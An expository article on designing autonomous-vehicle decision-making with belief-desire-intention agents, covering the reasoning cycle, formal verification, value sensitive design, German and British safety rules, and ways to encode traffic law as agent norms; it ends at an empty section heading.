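# Designing autonomous vehicles around human values with belief-desire-intention agents

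## What a BDI agent is and which part of the car it controls

An autonomous vehicle can do some or all of its driving without a person at the controls. Its software must keep the car in its lane and at a sensible speed, correcting many times a second. It must also make decisions, such as whether to overtake, when to give way and what to do if something blocks the road. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is one kind of program for making these decisions. It selects actions using an explicit record of its beliefs (what it treats as true), its desires (the outcomes it is meant to bring about) and its intentions (what it has committed to doing).

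Several researchers want such an agent to make a self-driving car's high-level decisions because people can read that record. Steven Umbrello and Roman Yampolskiy propose pairing the agent with a method for designing technology around the values of the people it affects. Human values, traffic law and ethical priorities would appear in the program as statements that an engineer or a regulator can inspect and a computer can check. The BDI model is about forty years old. It began in philosophy and was used in air-traffic control before researchers proposed it for cars.

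### From a theory of intention to a program

BDI began as an account of human intention. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, rejected the common philosophical view that intending to do something is just a matter of having the right desires and beliefs, on the ground that "we are planning creatures". A person can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no way to do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Intentions have to fit with one another and with the person's beliefs, because people use them to coordinate what they do over time. Bratman (1987) built this into a full planning theory, in which intentions are parts of partial plans, and people settle on an end first and fill in the means later. Philosophers still argue about the theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists critics who call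 the supposed demands for consistency a "myth" and recognise only the ordinary reasons for and against each action. A programmer can build consistency into an agent without settling that argument.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) addresses the problem that a machine agent needs time to work out its best course, and the world may change meanwhile in ways that invalidate the calculation. In the paper's design, the agent's existing plans reduce the work. A filter discards options that conflict with what the agent already intends, and the agent weighs only the rest. An override lets certain conflicting options through, so a car intending to go straight on would still consider braking for a child in the road. Someone has to set how sensitive the override is. If every surprise triggers it, the plans no longer save any effort, and if hardly anything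 does, the agent overlooks important options.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, gave an engineering argument for having beliefs, desires and intentions, using an air-traffic system as their example. The system needs beliefs because no single reading shows the whole situation. For example, it gets wind data only from some aircraft, at some places, some of the time. It needs desires because it has several objectives at once and may not be able to meet them all. It needs intentions to store its current choice, so that it can keep to that choice and reconsider only when a significant change occurs. Choosing afresh after every change, as classical decision theory would require, is slow, while running to the end regardless, as a conventional program does, is rigid.

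Working systems existed by then. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) traces the family of BDI languages to the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987. Rao and Georgeff's own air-traffic program, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once in trials on live radar data at Sydney airport.

These programs store beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data. Rao (1996), introducing the language AgentSpeak(L), observed that builders had tended to do this because reasoning in the full BDI logics was too complex. A *belief* is a statement about the world that the agent currently holds true. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in their survey, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, that beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. A *goal* is a state that the agent tries to bring about, and it is how the program represents a desire.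 A *plan* is a stored sequence of steps with a trigger and a condition on beliefs. In most systems, a programmer writes it in advance. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, write a plan as φ[α]ψ, meaning that when the agent believes φ, doing α is a reasonable way to achieve ψ. An *intention* is a goal together with the plan that the agent has committed to for reaching it.

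### One pass through the reasoning cycle

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h when the traffic light 60 metres ahead turns red. Its agent might hold this plan:

```
plan STOP_AT_LINE
  trigger     new belief: the light ahead is red
  condition   the agent believes it can stop gently before the line
  steps       1. ask the controllers to halt the car at the line
              2. wait until the agent believes the light is green
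              3. adopt the goal: cross the junction
```

Real BDI languages use a shorter notation for the same three parts. In Gwendolen, the language used in much of the work on cars, a plan has the form "trigger : { guard } <- body", where the guard is the condition.

The cycle starts with perception, when camera software reports a red light and its distance *d*. Other software uses *d* and the car's speed *v* to calculate the braking needed to stop, *v*²/2*d*, which here is about 1.6 metres per second squared. Suppose the designers have set 2.5 as the limit for a gentle stop. The agent receives only two statements, "the light is red" and "can stop gently", not the numbers. It then updates its beliefs, removing the old one that the light was green. If the light had changed when the car was only 30 metres away, the required braking would have been 3.2, and the agent would not have received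 the second statement.

Next the agent looks for plans whose trigger and condition both match. STOP_AT_LINE and COAST_TO_LINE both qualify. COAST_TO_LINE first eases off the power to save energy and requests braking only near the junction. A third plan, for hard braking, has the same trigger, but its condition isn't met. The agent must choose one of the two matching plans, and it selects STOP_AT_LINE, which becomes an intention. While that intention stands, the agent no longer considers suggestions to pull out and overtake the van in front.

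The agent then executes only one step of the plan, the request to halt, and returns to the top of the cycle with fresh perceptions. The second step may take a minute. Stringer and colleagues describe how Gwendolen handles such delays with a "wait for" instruction, which suspends the intention until the agent has the belief it is waiting for. The third step sets a new goal, which calls up other plans that can have their own conditions, such as an empty junction.

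The last step of each cycle is reconsideration. In Rao and Georgeff's version, the agent drops whatever it has achieved and whatever has become impossible. The designer chooses how readily it gives up anything else, and Rao and Georgeff describe three options. If a red light turns green while the car is still slowing down, a *blindly committed* agent rejects any change of belief that conflicts with its commitment and keeps stopping. A *single-minded* agent accepts the new belief and drops the intention to stop. An *open-minded* agent will also drop the intention when its goals change, perhaps because the passenger has asked to get out before the junction. The agent that ordered landings in OASIS was single-minded. It kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could make its slot, and a change in the wind was not enough on its own to make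 it start again.

### The agent, the controllers and the sensors

That cycle does not move the car directly. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered design, common to many autonomous systems, in which an agent directs continuous controllers and the controllers operate the hardware. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the autopilot can fly to a destination once the agent has chosen it, and the agent is needed again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens. The car at the junction divides the work in the same way, as follows.

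| Layer | Part played at the red light | How engineers examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses to stop, and later to set off | Formal verification of its decisions |
| Continuous control | Sets brake pressure and holds the lane | Mathematical analysis and simulation |
| Hardware | Cameras, brakes, steering, motor | Tests in real surroundings |

The agent needs a translator between it and the rest of the car. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) calls this translator an abstraction engine and shows how little information needs to pass through it. A cruise-control agent in a single lane receives four beliefs: that accelerating is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. An agent that also changes lanes needs seven, including that the left side is safe and that there is a car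 ahead in the lane. The agent also sends little back. It requests an action by name, and the abstraction engine runs the numerical code that carries it out.

The agent makes the decisions that have only a handful of distinct answers. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), which deals with vehicles driving in convoy, the agent decides when to join, when to leave and what to do in an emergency, choices that correspond in part to a human driver's. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues built a driverless taxi agent that accepts rides, finds a way round obstacles and, if a crash is unavoidable, picks the obstacle that will damage the vehicle least. The taxi operates on a square grid with stationary obstacles. The team wanted to verify the agent's plans and say they did not aim to evaluate a real-world application.

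Such a car can still use machine learning, mostly in the layers below the agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the executive decisions to a BDI agent and confines learned components to narrow functions such as classifying images. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop that Marie Farrell and colleagues organised, lists behaviour trees and state machines among the alternatives to BDI for the top layer and says they may suit some domains better. It also describes a more modest role for the agent, as a safety shell that monitors another controller and intercepts its unsafe actions.

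### Where a value can enter

The standard BDI model has no separate component for ethics. Agiollo and Omicini count an agent's values among its desires, along with its goals and preferences, and according to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), reasoning about norms is not a core part of standard BDI. The designer therefore has to distinguish between values, norms and goals. A *value* is something people consider important, such as safety, fairness or privacy, stated without specifying how to achieve it. A *norm* is a rule about what must, should or may be done in given conditions. A goal is a state that the agent tries to bring about. At the junction, the value is the safety of everyone on the road, the norm is that cars must stop at a red light, and the goal is to be stationary behind the line.

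The norm, the value behind it and the program's goals usually call for the same action, but they may not when an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind the waiting car. Read literally, the norm requires the car to stay where it is. The value behind the norm may be better served by rolling a few metres forward to let the ambulance past, and the program may contain no goal that covers the case.

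Values can enter a BDI agent at four points. The first is the design of its beliefs, which is easy to overlook because it comes before any decision. An agent can respond only to distinctions that its beliefs can express, so if it has no belief for "a cyclist is on the left", no plan can make room for one. The threshold of 2.5 in the example also reflects a value, although it looks like an engineering constant, because it sets how much discomfort for passengers, and how much risk from the car behind, is acceptable in an ordinary stop. A designer can also protect privacy by making sure that the agent never holds a belief about who a pedestrian is.

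The more familiar way to build values into a BDI agent is through its goals. A car whose only goal is to reach the destination will behave differently from one that also has the goal of keeping a wide gap from cyclists. The plan library matters as much, partly because leaving out a plan for an action has the same effect as prohibiting it. If the library contains no plan for crossing on red, the agent will not cross on red, however late the passenger is.

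The agent must also choose among plans that all apply. STOP_AT_LINE and COAST_TO_LINE both obey the law, but preferring one means ranking saving energy against, say, the patience of the driver behind. Such a ranking can be implicit in simple code. The taxi agent in *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) has one set of plans for unavoidable obstacles and another for harsh conditions such as an icy road. When the agent meets both at once, the obstacle plan goes first because it comes earlier in the program. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends making such priorities explicit by stating ethical constraints and preferences in the agent's goals and in its policies for prioritising them.

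### Why proponents want explicit reasons

Fisher and colleagues write that people care about what conventional software does and when. Once a program makes its own decisions, people also need to know why. A neural network can steer a car without a human, but it is often unclear why it made a particular move. A BDI agent can log the beliefs, goal and chosen plan that led to each move.

If the car drives through the red light and the log contains no belief that the light was red, the investigators should check the camera and the software that interprets its images. If the agent believed the light was red and chose to cross anyway, the fault is in its plans or in how it selects among them. Fisher and colleagues consider the difference between endangering people knowingly and doing so through a mistaken belief important, and they expect the public to care about it too. Explicit plans are also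 easier to change. Rao and Georgeff report that after plans replaced the FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator, changing the simulated pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months.

Readable plans are also well suited to *model checking*, an automatic search through all executions of a model or program to test whether a stated property always holds. An engineer might require that whenever the agent believes that the light is red and that the car can stop gently, the agent eventually asks for a halt. This is written □((B red ∧ B can_stop_gently) → ◊A halt), where □ means "always", ◊ "eventually", B "the agent believes" and A "the agent performs". AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, runs the agent's actual code. Each time a belief might arrive from outside, the tool explores one branch in which it does and another in which it does not, so four yes-or-no beliefs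 give sixteen combinations to explore at a single moment. If some run violates the property, the tool returns that run as a counterexample. It would find one for a single-minded version of the agent above, in which the agent picks COAST_TO_LINE, the light turns green before the car needs its brakes, and the agent drops the intention without having asked for a halt. The driving in that run is good, so the engineer would loosen the property and leave the plan alone. The search covers only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, so a car that passes the check can still drive through a red light that its camera misses.

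## Finding the values and turning them into requirements

Someone must choose a property before a model checker can test an agent against it. The red-light example assumed several such choices, including the limit for a gentle stop, which the designers set without asking the passengers or the driver behind. Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for making these choices that takes into account the people they affect. Batya Friedman and colleagues developed it for information technology in the 1990s, and others have since tried it on care robots, cargo drones and cars.

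### Value sensitive design

The method adds three kinds of investigation to a company's existing development process. Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020) set them out for carmakers in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*. In a *conceptual* investigation, the team works out whom the product will affect, what those people value and where their values conflict. An *empirical* investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to test the team's assumptions, and later to check whether a prototype delivers what people wanted. A *technical* investigation examines how a particular technology affects those values. A camera in the cabin, for instance, makes passengers safer but reduces their privacy. The team repeats these investigations because a result in one often contradicts an assumption in another.

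VSD also considers indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it, alongside direct stakeholders, who interact with it. In *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021) treat the designers, engineers and occupants of a self-driving car as direct stakeholders, and pedestrians and the companies that commission the cars as indirect ones. A cyclist on the same road didn't buy the car and will never ride in it, so ordinary market research would probably miss them.

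Interviews produce words such as "respect" and "safety", which an engineer can't build or test. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the *value hierarchy* to get from one to the other. Values stand at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel's slides for KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, separate two tasks. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, and specification makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context. One of van de Poel's own examples, as Delft Design for Values (2018) recounts, is a system for keeping chickens. For a car, part of a hierarchy might look like this, with illustrative figures:

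```
VALUE   respect for cyclists
  NORM   do not endanger a cyclist when overtaking
    REQUIREMENT   leave a gap of at least 1.5 m at up to 50 km/h, 2 m above that
    REQUIREMENT   drop back if the gap is about to fall below this
  NORM   do not put pressure on a cyclist from behind
    REQUIREMENT   follow at least 2 seconds behind
    REQUIREMENT   do not sound the horn to make a cyclist move over
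```

The steps down the hierarchy specify how the car is to honour the value, and engineers can trace each requirement back up to its purpose. An engineer who wants to cut the gap from 1.5 to 1.2 metres can see which norm the change puts at risk. The steps down are judgements, though, because "respect" doesn't imply a specific distance. Another team could start from the same value and choose a different gap, or decide that speed matters more than distance.

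Technical investigation then shows what the car must do to meet the requirement. Suppose its sensors measure the gap to within 0.2 metres, so that it has to aim for 1.7 metres to be sure of leaving 1.5. If the cyclist's outer elbow is 1 metre from the kerb and the car is 1.9 metres wide, the car's far side will be 4.6 metres from the kerb. In a lane 3.3 metres wide, the car must cross the centre line by 1.3 metres. The requirement meant to protect the cyclist therefore creates a risk for people in oncoming traffic, so the agent needs a belief about that traffic.

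If the oncoming lane is busy, the car has to follow the cyclist. At the cyclist's 18 km/h, 500 metres takes 100 seconds instead of the 36 it would take at 50 km/h, so the occupants and everyone behind them lose about a minute. The BDI program represents all this as one overtaking plan, which applies when the agent believes that it can leave the required gap and that the oncoming lane is clear. As at the red light, the agent does not receive the numbers.

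### Umbrello and Yampolskiy's proposal

Umbrello and Yampolskiy pair the BDI agent with a design method called value sensitive design (VSD). They worry that when a car's decision-making is opaque, neither its designers nor its users can tell whether it embodies the values they asked for. They therefore concentrate on explainability and verifiability. People should be able to trace the reasoning behind a decision, and that reasoning should be consistent enough to check.

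Umbrello and Yampolskiy have the design team find the stakeholders by tracing the car's path from development to use, and then identify their values. Safety and lawfulness are already values in road traffic, and conceptual work adds trust, autonomy, transparency and privacy. The team then uses van de Poel's hierarchy to turn these values into requirements. Umbrello and Yampolskiy choose a belief-desire-intention model because it has separate controllers and stores its beliefs, and they rely on formal verification to check that the agent's code does not violate values such as safety. They acknowledge that this verification does not cover the rest of the vehicle.

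Their evidence that engineers can build such a system comes from platoons led by a human driver, where researchers have already verified a BDI agent's decisions. But platooning is an easy case for values, because the vehicles behind the leader make few decisions, and those decisions seldom set a passenger's interests against a cyclist's.

The paper reports no implementation and no consultation with stakeholders. Its diagram of the value hierarchy has generic boxes marked "norm" and "design requirement", and the discussion of its example, transparency, doesn't produce a requirement that an engineer could test. The paper treats transparency as a means to other values, since publishing everything could expose people's driving habits or help someone tamper with the code.

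It is also unclear which software the BDI model is meant to describe. Umbrello and Yampolskiy want to apply it to what they call "decision matrix algorithms", and their main example is AdaBoost. This machine-learning method trains a series of simple classifiers, each focused on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their weighted votes. AdaBoost could learn to label a shape in a camera image as a cyclist, but it has no goals and does not commit to a plan. Its answers come from adding up many small votes, so it hardly offers the readable reasons that make BDI attractive.

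The confusion matters because designers build values into the two kinds of software differently. They influence a learned classifier through their choice of training data, which is where the paper recommends involving stakeholders, whereas they write a BDI agent's goals and plans. A team could use both by putting the classifiers in the perception software and the agent above them, but the paper does not assign AdaBoost to either layer. It also concedes that the rigid structure of its design "naturally precludes any built-in learning, planning, and adaptation", which is odd for a system whose main algorithms learn from data. The concession is broader than necessary, since other researchers have found several ways to add learned components to BDI agents.

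Pairing VSD with BDI agents is still a reasonable idea because each provides something the other lacks. VSD provides a method of finding values, and a BDI agent has places to store them. Evidence of how well this way of finding values works on a real vehicle has to come from other work.

### The family vehicle

Graubohm and colleagues, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig, applied VSD to autoELF, a driverless family car. It was one of four prototypes that institutes from eight German universities planned to demonstrate by 2022. The team studied what a parent at the wheel does besides driving, such as making sure children get in and out safely.

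An earlier analysis had considered only passengers' needs. The designers now listed ten groups of stakeholders, including developers, remote control room operators and environmental associations. They assigned values to the groups they considered most important, then noted which values each of the car's planned functions would serve or harm.

| Planned function | Values served | Values harmed |
|---|---|---|
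| Let people in and out only at suitable spots | Safety, accessibility, simplicity, traceability | Mobility, freedom, efficiency |
| Limit the rights of some passengers, such as minors | Safety, trust | Mobility, freedom, privacy |
| Watch the interior by video | Safety, efficiency, traceability, transparency | Freedom, trust, privacy, ownership |

Some of these entries don't show where people disagree. If the car stops children from changing the destination, the gains in safety and trust go mostly to the parents, while the children lose freedom. Allowing exits only at suitable spots could raise or lower trust, because a passenger may feel looked after, or may feel trapped while the car looks for somewhere to stop.

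The paper reports no requirement that changed as a result, but it shows how a value could be turned into a requirement. A decision not to keep health data, out of concern for privacy, becomes "the system shall delete health data of passengers after their ride is completed". This example illustrates the method, and the team had not yet held the interviews that would show whether passengers had such concerns. Only the design team took part in the conceptual work, though Graubohm and colleagues write that a car intended for the market would definitely need outside experts. The team listed other road users as stakeholders but gave them no values of their own, because it regarded stopping places and door opening as matters for the driving software.

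So the exercise gave the team a longer list of people and a clearer view of the conflicts among them, but it didn't settle any of those conflicts. In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues report a similar experience with a farming and food robot. VSD broadened the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements, but one of the five constraints the paper lists is that it was unclear what to do when values conflict.

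### Finding conflicts with a model

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose starting from the conflicts. They doubt that abstract interviews or ready-made lists of values are enough on their own, and prefer to show people specific situations in which the car fails someone. They illustrate their five-step procedure with the example of cyclists who feel intimidated by cars that pass too closely.

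1. The developers write down rough and deliberately conservative assumptions about what stakeholders value. To bring conflicts to the surface, they can begin with a car that gives the cyclist's comfort only a little weight.
2. They build a simplified model of the car and the cyclist, giving each its own goals, beliefs and possible actions. The car's beliefs include what it takes to be a safe distance.
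3. They use simulation, or an exhaustive search of the situations the model can reach, to find cases where the goals clash. Here the search turns up passes that obey the law and still make the cyclist uncomfortable.
4. They show these cases to stakeholders, as descriptions or as simulations, and vary details such as the lighting and the road surface.
5. They correct the values and the model in light of the answers, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until both reflect what stakeholders expect well enough.

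In the example, the fourth step shows that cyclists care not only about distance but also about wheel spray, noise and obstruction, which are missing from the hierarchy above. A gap of 1.5 metres may be fine on a dry road but unpleasant beside a puddle, so the team would have to add a requirement to slow down or leave more room in the wet, and give the agent a belief that the road is wet.

Rakow and colleagues then consider how to redesign a car whose goals are a short journey and comfortable cyclists, but which can't detect a cyclist's discomfort. The car therefore believes that its close overtakes satisfy both goals. The designers can improve its beliefs by enabling it to recognise signs of discomfort, disable close overtakes, or relax the goal of a short journey. Any one of these changes may be enough to remove the conflict. Disabling close overtakes is probably the easiest to verify,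 because it doesn't depend on software detecting a cyclist's discomfort from a moving car.

The cyclist case is a thought experiment. The paper reports no sessions with real cyclists and gives no passing distance in metres. The search in step 3 can only find clashes between goals that someone has put in the model, and in the example the spray is noticed because a person mentions it. Much therefore depends on who is invited to look at the scenarios. Rakow and colleagues also want to collect complaints after the car is on the road. They note that if the car logs only distance and speed, developers may have to start recording light, road conditions and splashing before they can explain why a cyclist felt intimidated.

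### Values that come from governments

Design teams get some values from public authorities. Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which published twenty rules. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the fourteen-member commission, which included a Catholic bishop, philosophers, lawyers, the head of the consumer federation, the president of the country's main automobile club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. No member came from a cyclists' or pedestrians' organisation.

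Several rules are norms. The state should license automated driving only if it is expected to do less harm than human driving. Cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If harm is unavoidable, the car must accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury to people, and it must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. Designers can partly meet this last norm by withholding beliefs about these characteristics from the agent, as they can to protect privacy.

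The commission recognised that putting people before property could go wrong if the property is a road tanker whose load then spills, or equipment that keeps a city's power on. It adopted the rule anyway, because a plausible rule engineers could implement seemed better than a perfect one they could not. It rejected trading one person's life against another's, but thought programming cars to minimise injuries could be justifiable if this lowered everyone's risk equally before any accident. It compared this to compulsory vaccination. The members did not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all.

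Parts of this voluntary code became law in 2021. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find two of the code's rules in the new statute. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and when it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. They argue that the Act still handles unavoidable accidents poorly. They also point to a problem in ordinary driving. When a car chooses its passing distance between a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other, it is distributing risk between them, even if no crash is imminent.

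Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and making the roads safer with them than without them. The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten principles. One is that vehicles should interact safely with those most at risk in a collision, which includes being considerate around cyclists. Another is that they should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, so fewer injuries to passengers could not make up for more injuries to cyclists.

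The statement is not yet in force. According to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, the consultation ends on 9 September 2026 and the final text should go to Parliament for approval in 2027. Once the statement is in force, the transport secretary must have "particular regard" to it in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft contains no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show a statistically significant difference in collisions. It also leaves out explainability, one of Umbrello and Yampolskiy's two central values, which the Department for Transport believes other parts of the regulations can handle better.

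### Moral overload and who decides

The team now has values from interviews, its own analysis and two kinds of official text, and it can't satisfy all of them. TU Delft's web lecture *Dilemma of Moral Overload* defines a moral dilemma as a case in which an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both. *Moral overload* means having too many such obligations to fulfil at once. The car behind the cyclist should give the cyclist room, leave the lane clear for oncoming drivers and get its passengers to their destination in a reasonable time, but on a narrow road it can't do all three.

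Engineers can sometimes resolve a conflict between values by finding a new design that satisfies all of them. Following earlier work on moral overload, *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (Santoni de Sio, 2016) describes this as the point of innovation. Graubohm and colleagues suggest keeping health monitoring off until a passenger agrees to it, since some passengers may want it and others may find it intrusive. For the cyclist, the route planner could avoid narrow roads at busy times, but that only moves the problem if the people on the other road don't want the traffic.

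Some disagreements will therefore remain, and a vote may not settle them. Suppose the car can follow the cyclist, pass wide over the centre line or take a detour, and three people rank the options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Detour | Pass wide | Follow |
| Passenger | Pass wide | Follow | Detour |
| Resident who drives the other way | Follow | Detour | Pass wide |

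Two of the three prefer the detour to passing wide, two prefer passing wide to following, and two prefer following to the detour. Whichever option the team picks, a majority prefers another.

Answers can also depend on how researchers ask. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in the UK about a self-driving bus and held two workshops on the same subject. Safety, legality and trust were the leading values, and cost was the least important. But the workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicle should always obey the rules of the road, while survey respondents, faced with a choice between breaking a rule and causing an injury, preferred it to break the rule. Reed and colleagues think people may have understood the scenarios differently. A designer who had used only the survey or only the workshops would not have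 seen this disagreement.

VSD has no rule for who makes the final decision. In Rakow and colleagues' procedure, someone has to judge when the model reflects stakeholders' expectations well enough to stop, and in practice that will probably be the developers. Graubohm and colleagues would let each family adjust how closely it monitors its own passengers, which is sensible when the people in conflict share a household. It would be a poor way to set the distance for passing cyclists, because the owner would be choosing a risk that the cyclist bears.

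In Britain, the transport secretary decides the overall safety standard. When the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three possible standards, every respondent agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary. In a later consultation, 56% supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Some respondents to the most recent call for evidence still considered it too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. The Act would have allowed a higher standard, but the draft sets the minimum, on the grounds that nobody had defined a measurable higher one and that departing from the planned international rules would delay the cars and their safety benefits.

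That decision leaves much to the manufacturer. The draft doesn't set a passing distance and instead refers to traffic law and the Highway Code. Where those don't give a number, such as for the extra room a cyclist needs on a wet road, the manufacturer will have to choose one.

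## Writing traffic law as rules the agent can apply

The Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, contains 307 rules written for people. Those that use "must" have legal backing, while those that use "should" are advice. Rule 226, on driving in fog, is one of the simpler ones. Drivers must use headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, which generally means they can't see further than 100 metres. They may also use fog lights, but must switch them off when visibility improves.

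A programmer can build this rule into a BDI agent's plans, store it as a norm beside the agent's beliefs and goals, or put it in a separate program that the agent consults. The choice affects how easily an inspector can find the rule, how easily an engineer can replace it, and whether the agent can knowingly break it.

### Rules inside the plans

Two plans would cover most of rule 226. One switches the headlights on when the agent comes to believe that visibility is seriously reduced, and the other switches the fog lights off when it comes to believe that visibility is clear. Writing the rule as plans needs no change to the BDI language, and a model checker can examine the rule along with the rest of the program. But the law is then scattered across the plan library. An inspector has to find every plan that controls the lights, and an engineer preparing the car for another country has to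 edit the program itself.

The agent also has no record that it is obeying a law, so it can't weigh the law against anything else. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, keep norms in the plans but let the agent choose whether to comply. They turn each norm into a goal with up to three plans: one complies, one violates the norm, and one covers cases where it doesn't apply. The designer labels the plans with their consequences, such as a fine or a loss of reputation, and the agent chooses a plan based on which consequences it prefers. In their example, a commuter who takes the train can buy a ticket or risk the fine. Of the seven earlier approaches they compare, only one works with unmodified BDI languages, and none lets an agent add steps to a plan to comply.

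Their method has trouble with norms that forbid a state, such as being stationary in the middle of a junction. To obey such a norm, an agent must predict where a plan will lead before choosing it, and BDI languages don't provide this look-ahead. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead. The Highway Code already does this at box junctions, where drivers must not enter the yellow box until their exit is clear, with an exception for some right turns.

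### From the text of a rule to a plan

A hand-written plan depends on how one programmer reads the text. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) proposes deriving the plan in stages, as part of a machine-readable Highway Code. One example is rule 170, on junctions, which the paper condenses to three instructions: watch out for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and do not enter until there is a large enough gap.

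1. **Space.** A logic called USL-TR, which Schwammberger and Alves (2021) introduced in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, describes what occupies each stretch of road at a given moment. A safe gap for car E is *free* ∧ ℓ ≥ *size*(E), a free stretch whose length ℓ is at least what the car needs. The symbol ⌢ joins neighbouring stretches, so *re*(E) ⌢ *free* means that there is free space directly ahead of the space that E occupies.
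2. **Order.** A flowchart puts the rule's steps in sequence. The car starts away from the junction, arrives at it, makes its checks and only then drives onto it.
3. **Time.** The flowchart becomes a *timed automaton*, a set of states with clocks and with conditions for moving between them. To get from "at the junction" to the gap check, the car must satisfy ¬∃c: *pc*(c) ∧ ¬*pa*(E), meaning that there is no potential collision with any road user c and no pedestrian ahead of E. A clock allows for the time that the checks take. If there is no safe gap, the car goes back and checks everything again.
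4. **Plan.** The conditions supply the trigger and guard of a BDI plan, and the state supplies its action. With "~" for "not", the result is:

```
~potential-collision : ~pedestrian-ahead <- checkForSafeGap;
```

The stages make the translation easier to review, because a lawyer could check the flowchart without reading the logic. However, the last step loses much of the rule. The plan has no clock and doesn't specify how large the gap must be, and it ends with a check rather than an action for entering the junction or waiting. Alves and Schwammberger describe their work as a research preview and have not yet built the agent.

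Pedestrians are hard to represent even in the first stage. USL-TR has no pavements, so it represents a pedestrian as a static object occupying the full width of the road. Schwammberger and Alves worked from a version of rule 170 that gave priority to people who had started to cross. Under the version in Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, drivers should also give way to people *waiting* to cross. USL-TR can represent someone waiting on the pavement only as an obstacle already in the road.

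### Norms beside beliefs and desires

Other researchers keep the law separate from the agent's plans by adding a new kind of mental state to the BDI model, as the BOID architecture does with obligations. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) explains that BOID settles conflicts using priorities the designer assigns. If a passenger is late and the road has a 50 km/h limit, a "selfish" agent prioritizes its desire to arrive and speeds, while a "social" agent prioritizes its obligation. Agents in another architecture, NoA, always comply with norms because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with them.

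Tufiş and Ganascia, in *Normative rational agents*, describe how a norm could enter the reasoning cycle, a design they also present in the book chapter *Grafting norms onto the BDI agent model*. They give each norm six parts, which for the headlight duty in rule 226 might be:

| Part | Headlights in fog |
|---|---|
| Type (obligation, prohibition or permission) | Obligation |
| Activation condition | Visibility is seriously reduced |
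| Expiry condition | Visibility is clear |
| Content | Headlights are on |
| Sanction | A fine |
| Reward | None |

The agent keeps its norms in a list. A norm has no effect until the agent believes that its activation condition holds and its expiry condition doesn't. The agent then creates an active copy of the norm and checks it for conflicts with its other active norms and current intentions. If there are none, the agent adds the state the norm requires, such as "headlights are on", to its desires, and the ordinary BDI cycle handles it like any other desire. For a prohibition, the agent adds a desire for the opposite of the prohibited state. If there is a conflict, the agent compares the consequences of each course of action and either adopts the norm or breaks it.

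This design keeps the law in one place and lets the agent learn new norms while it is running. A car crossing a border could receive the next country's rules as messages, although Tufiş and Ganascia assume the sender is a trusted authority. The design requires a modified reasoning cycle, and someone has to decide which consequences are worse. Tufiş and Ganascia found it difficult to evaluate the design quantitatively and illustrated it with a scenario inspired by science fiction.

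### RoTRA, an adviser outside the agent

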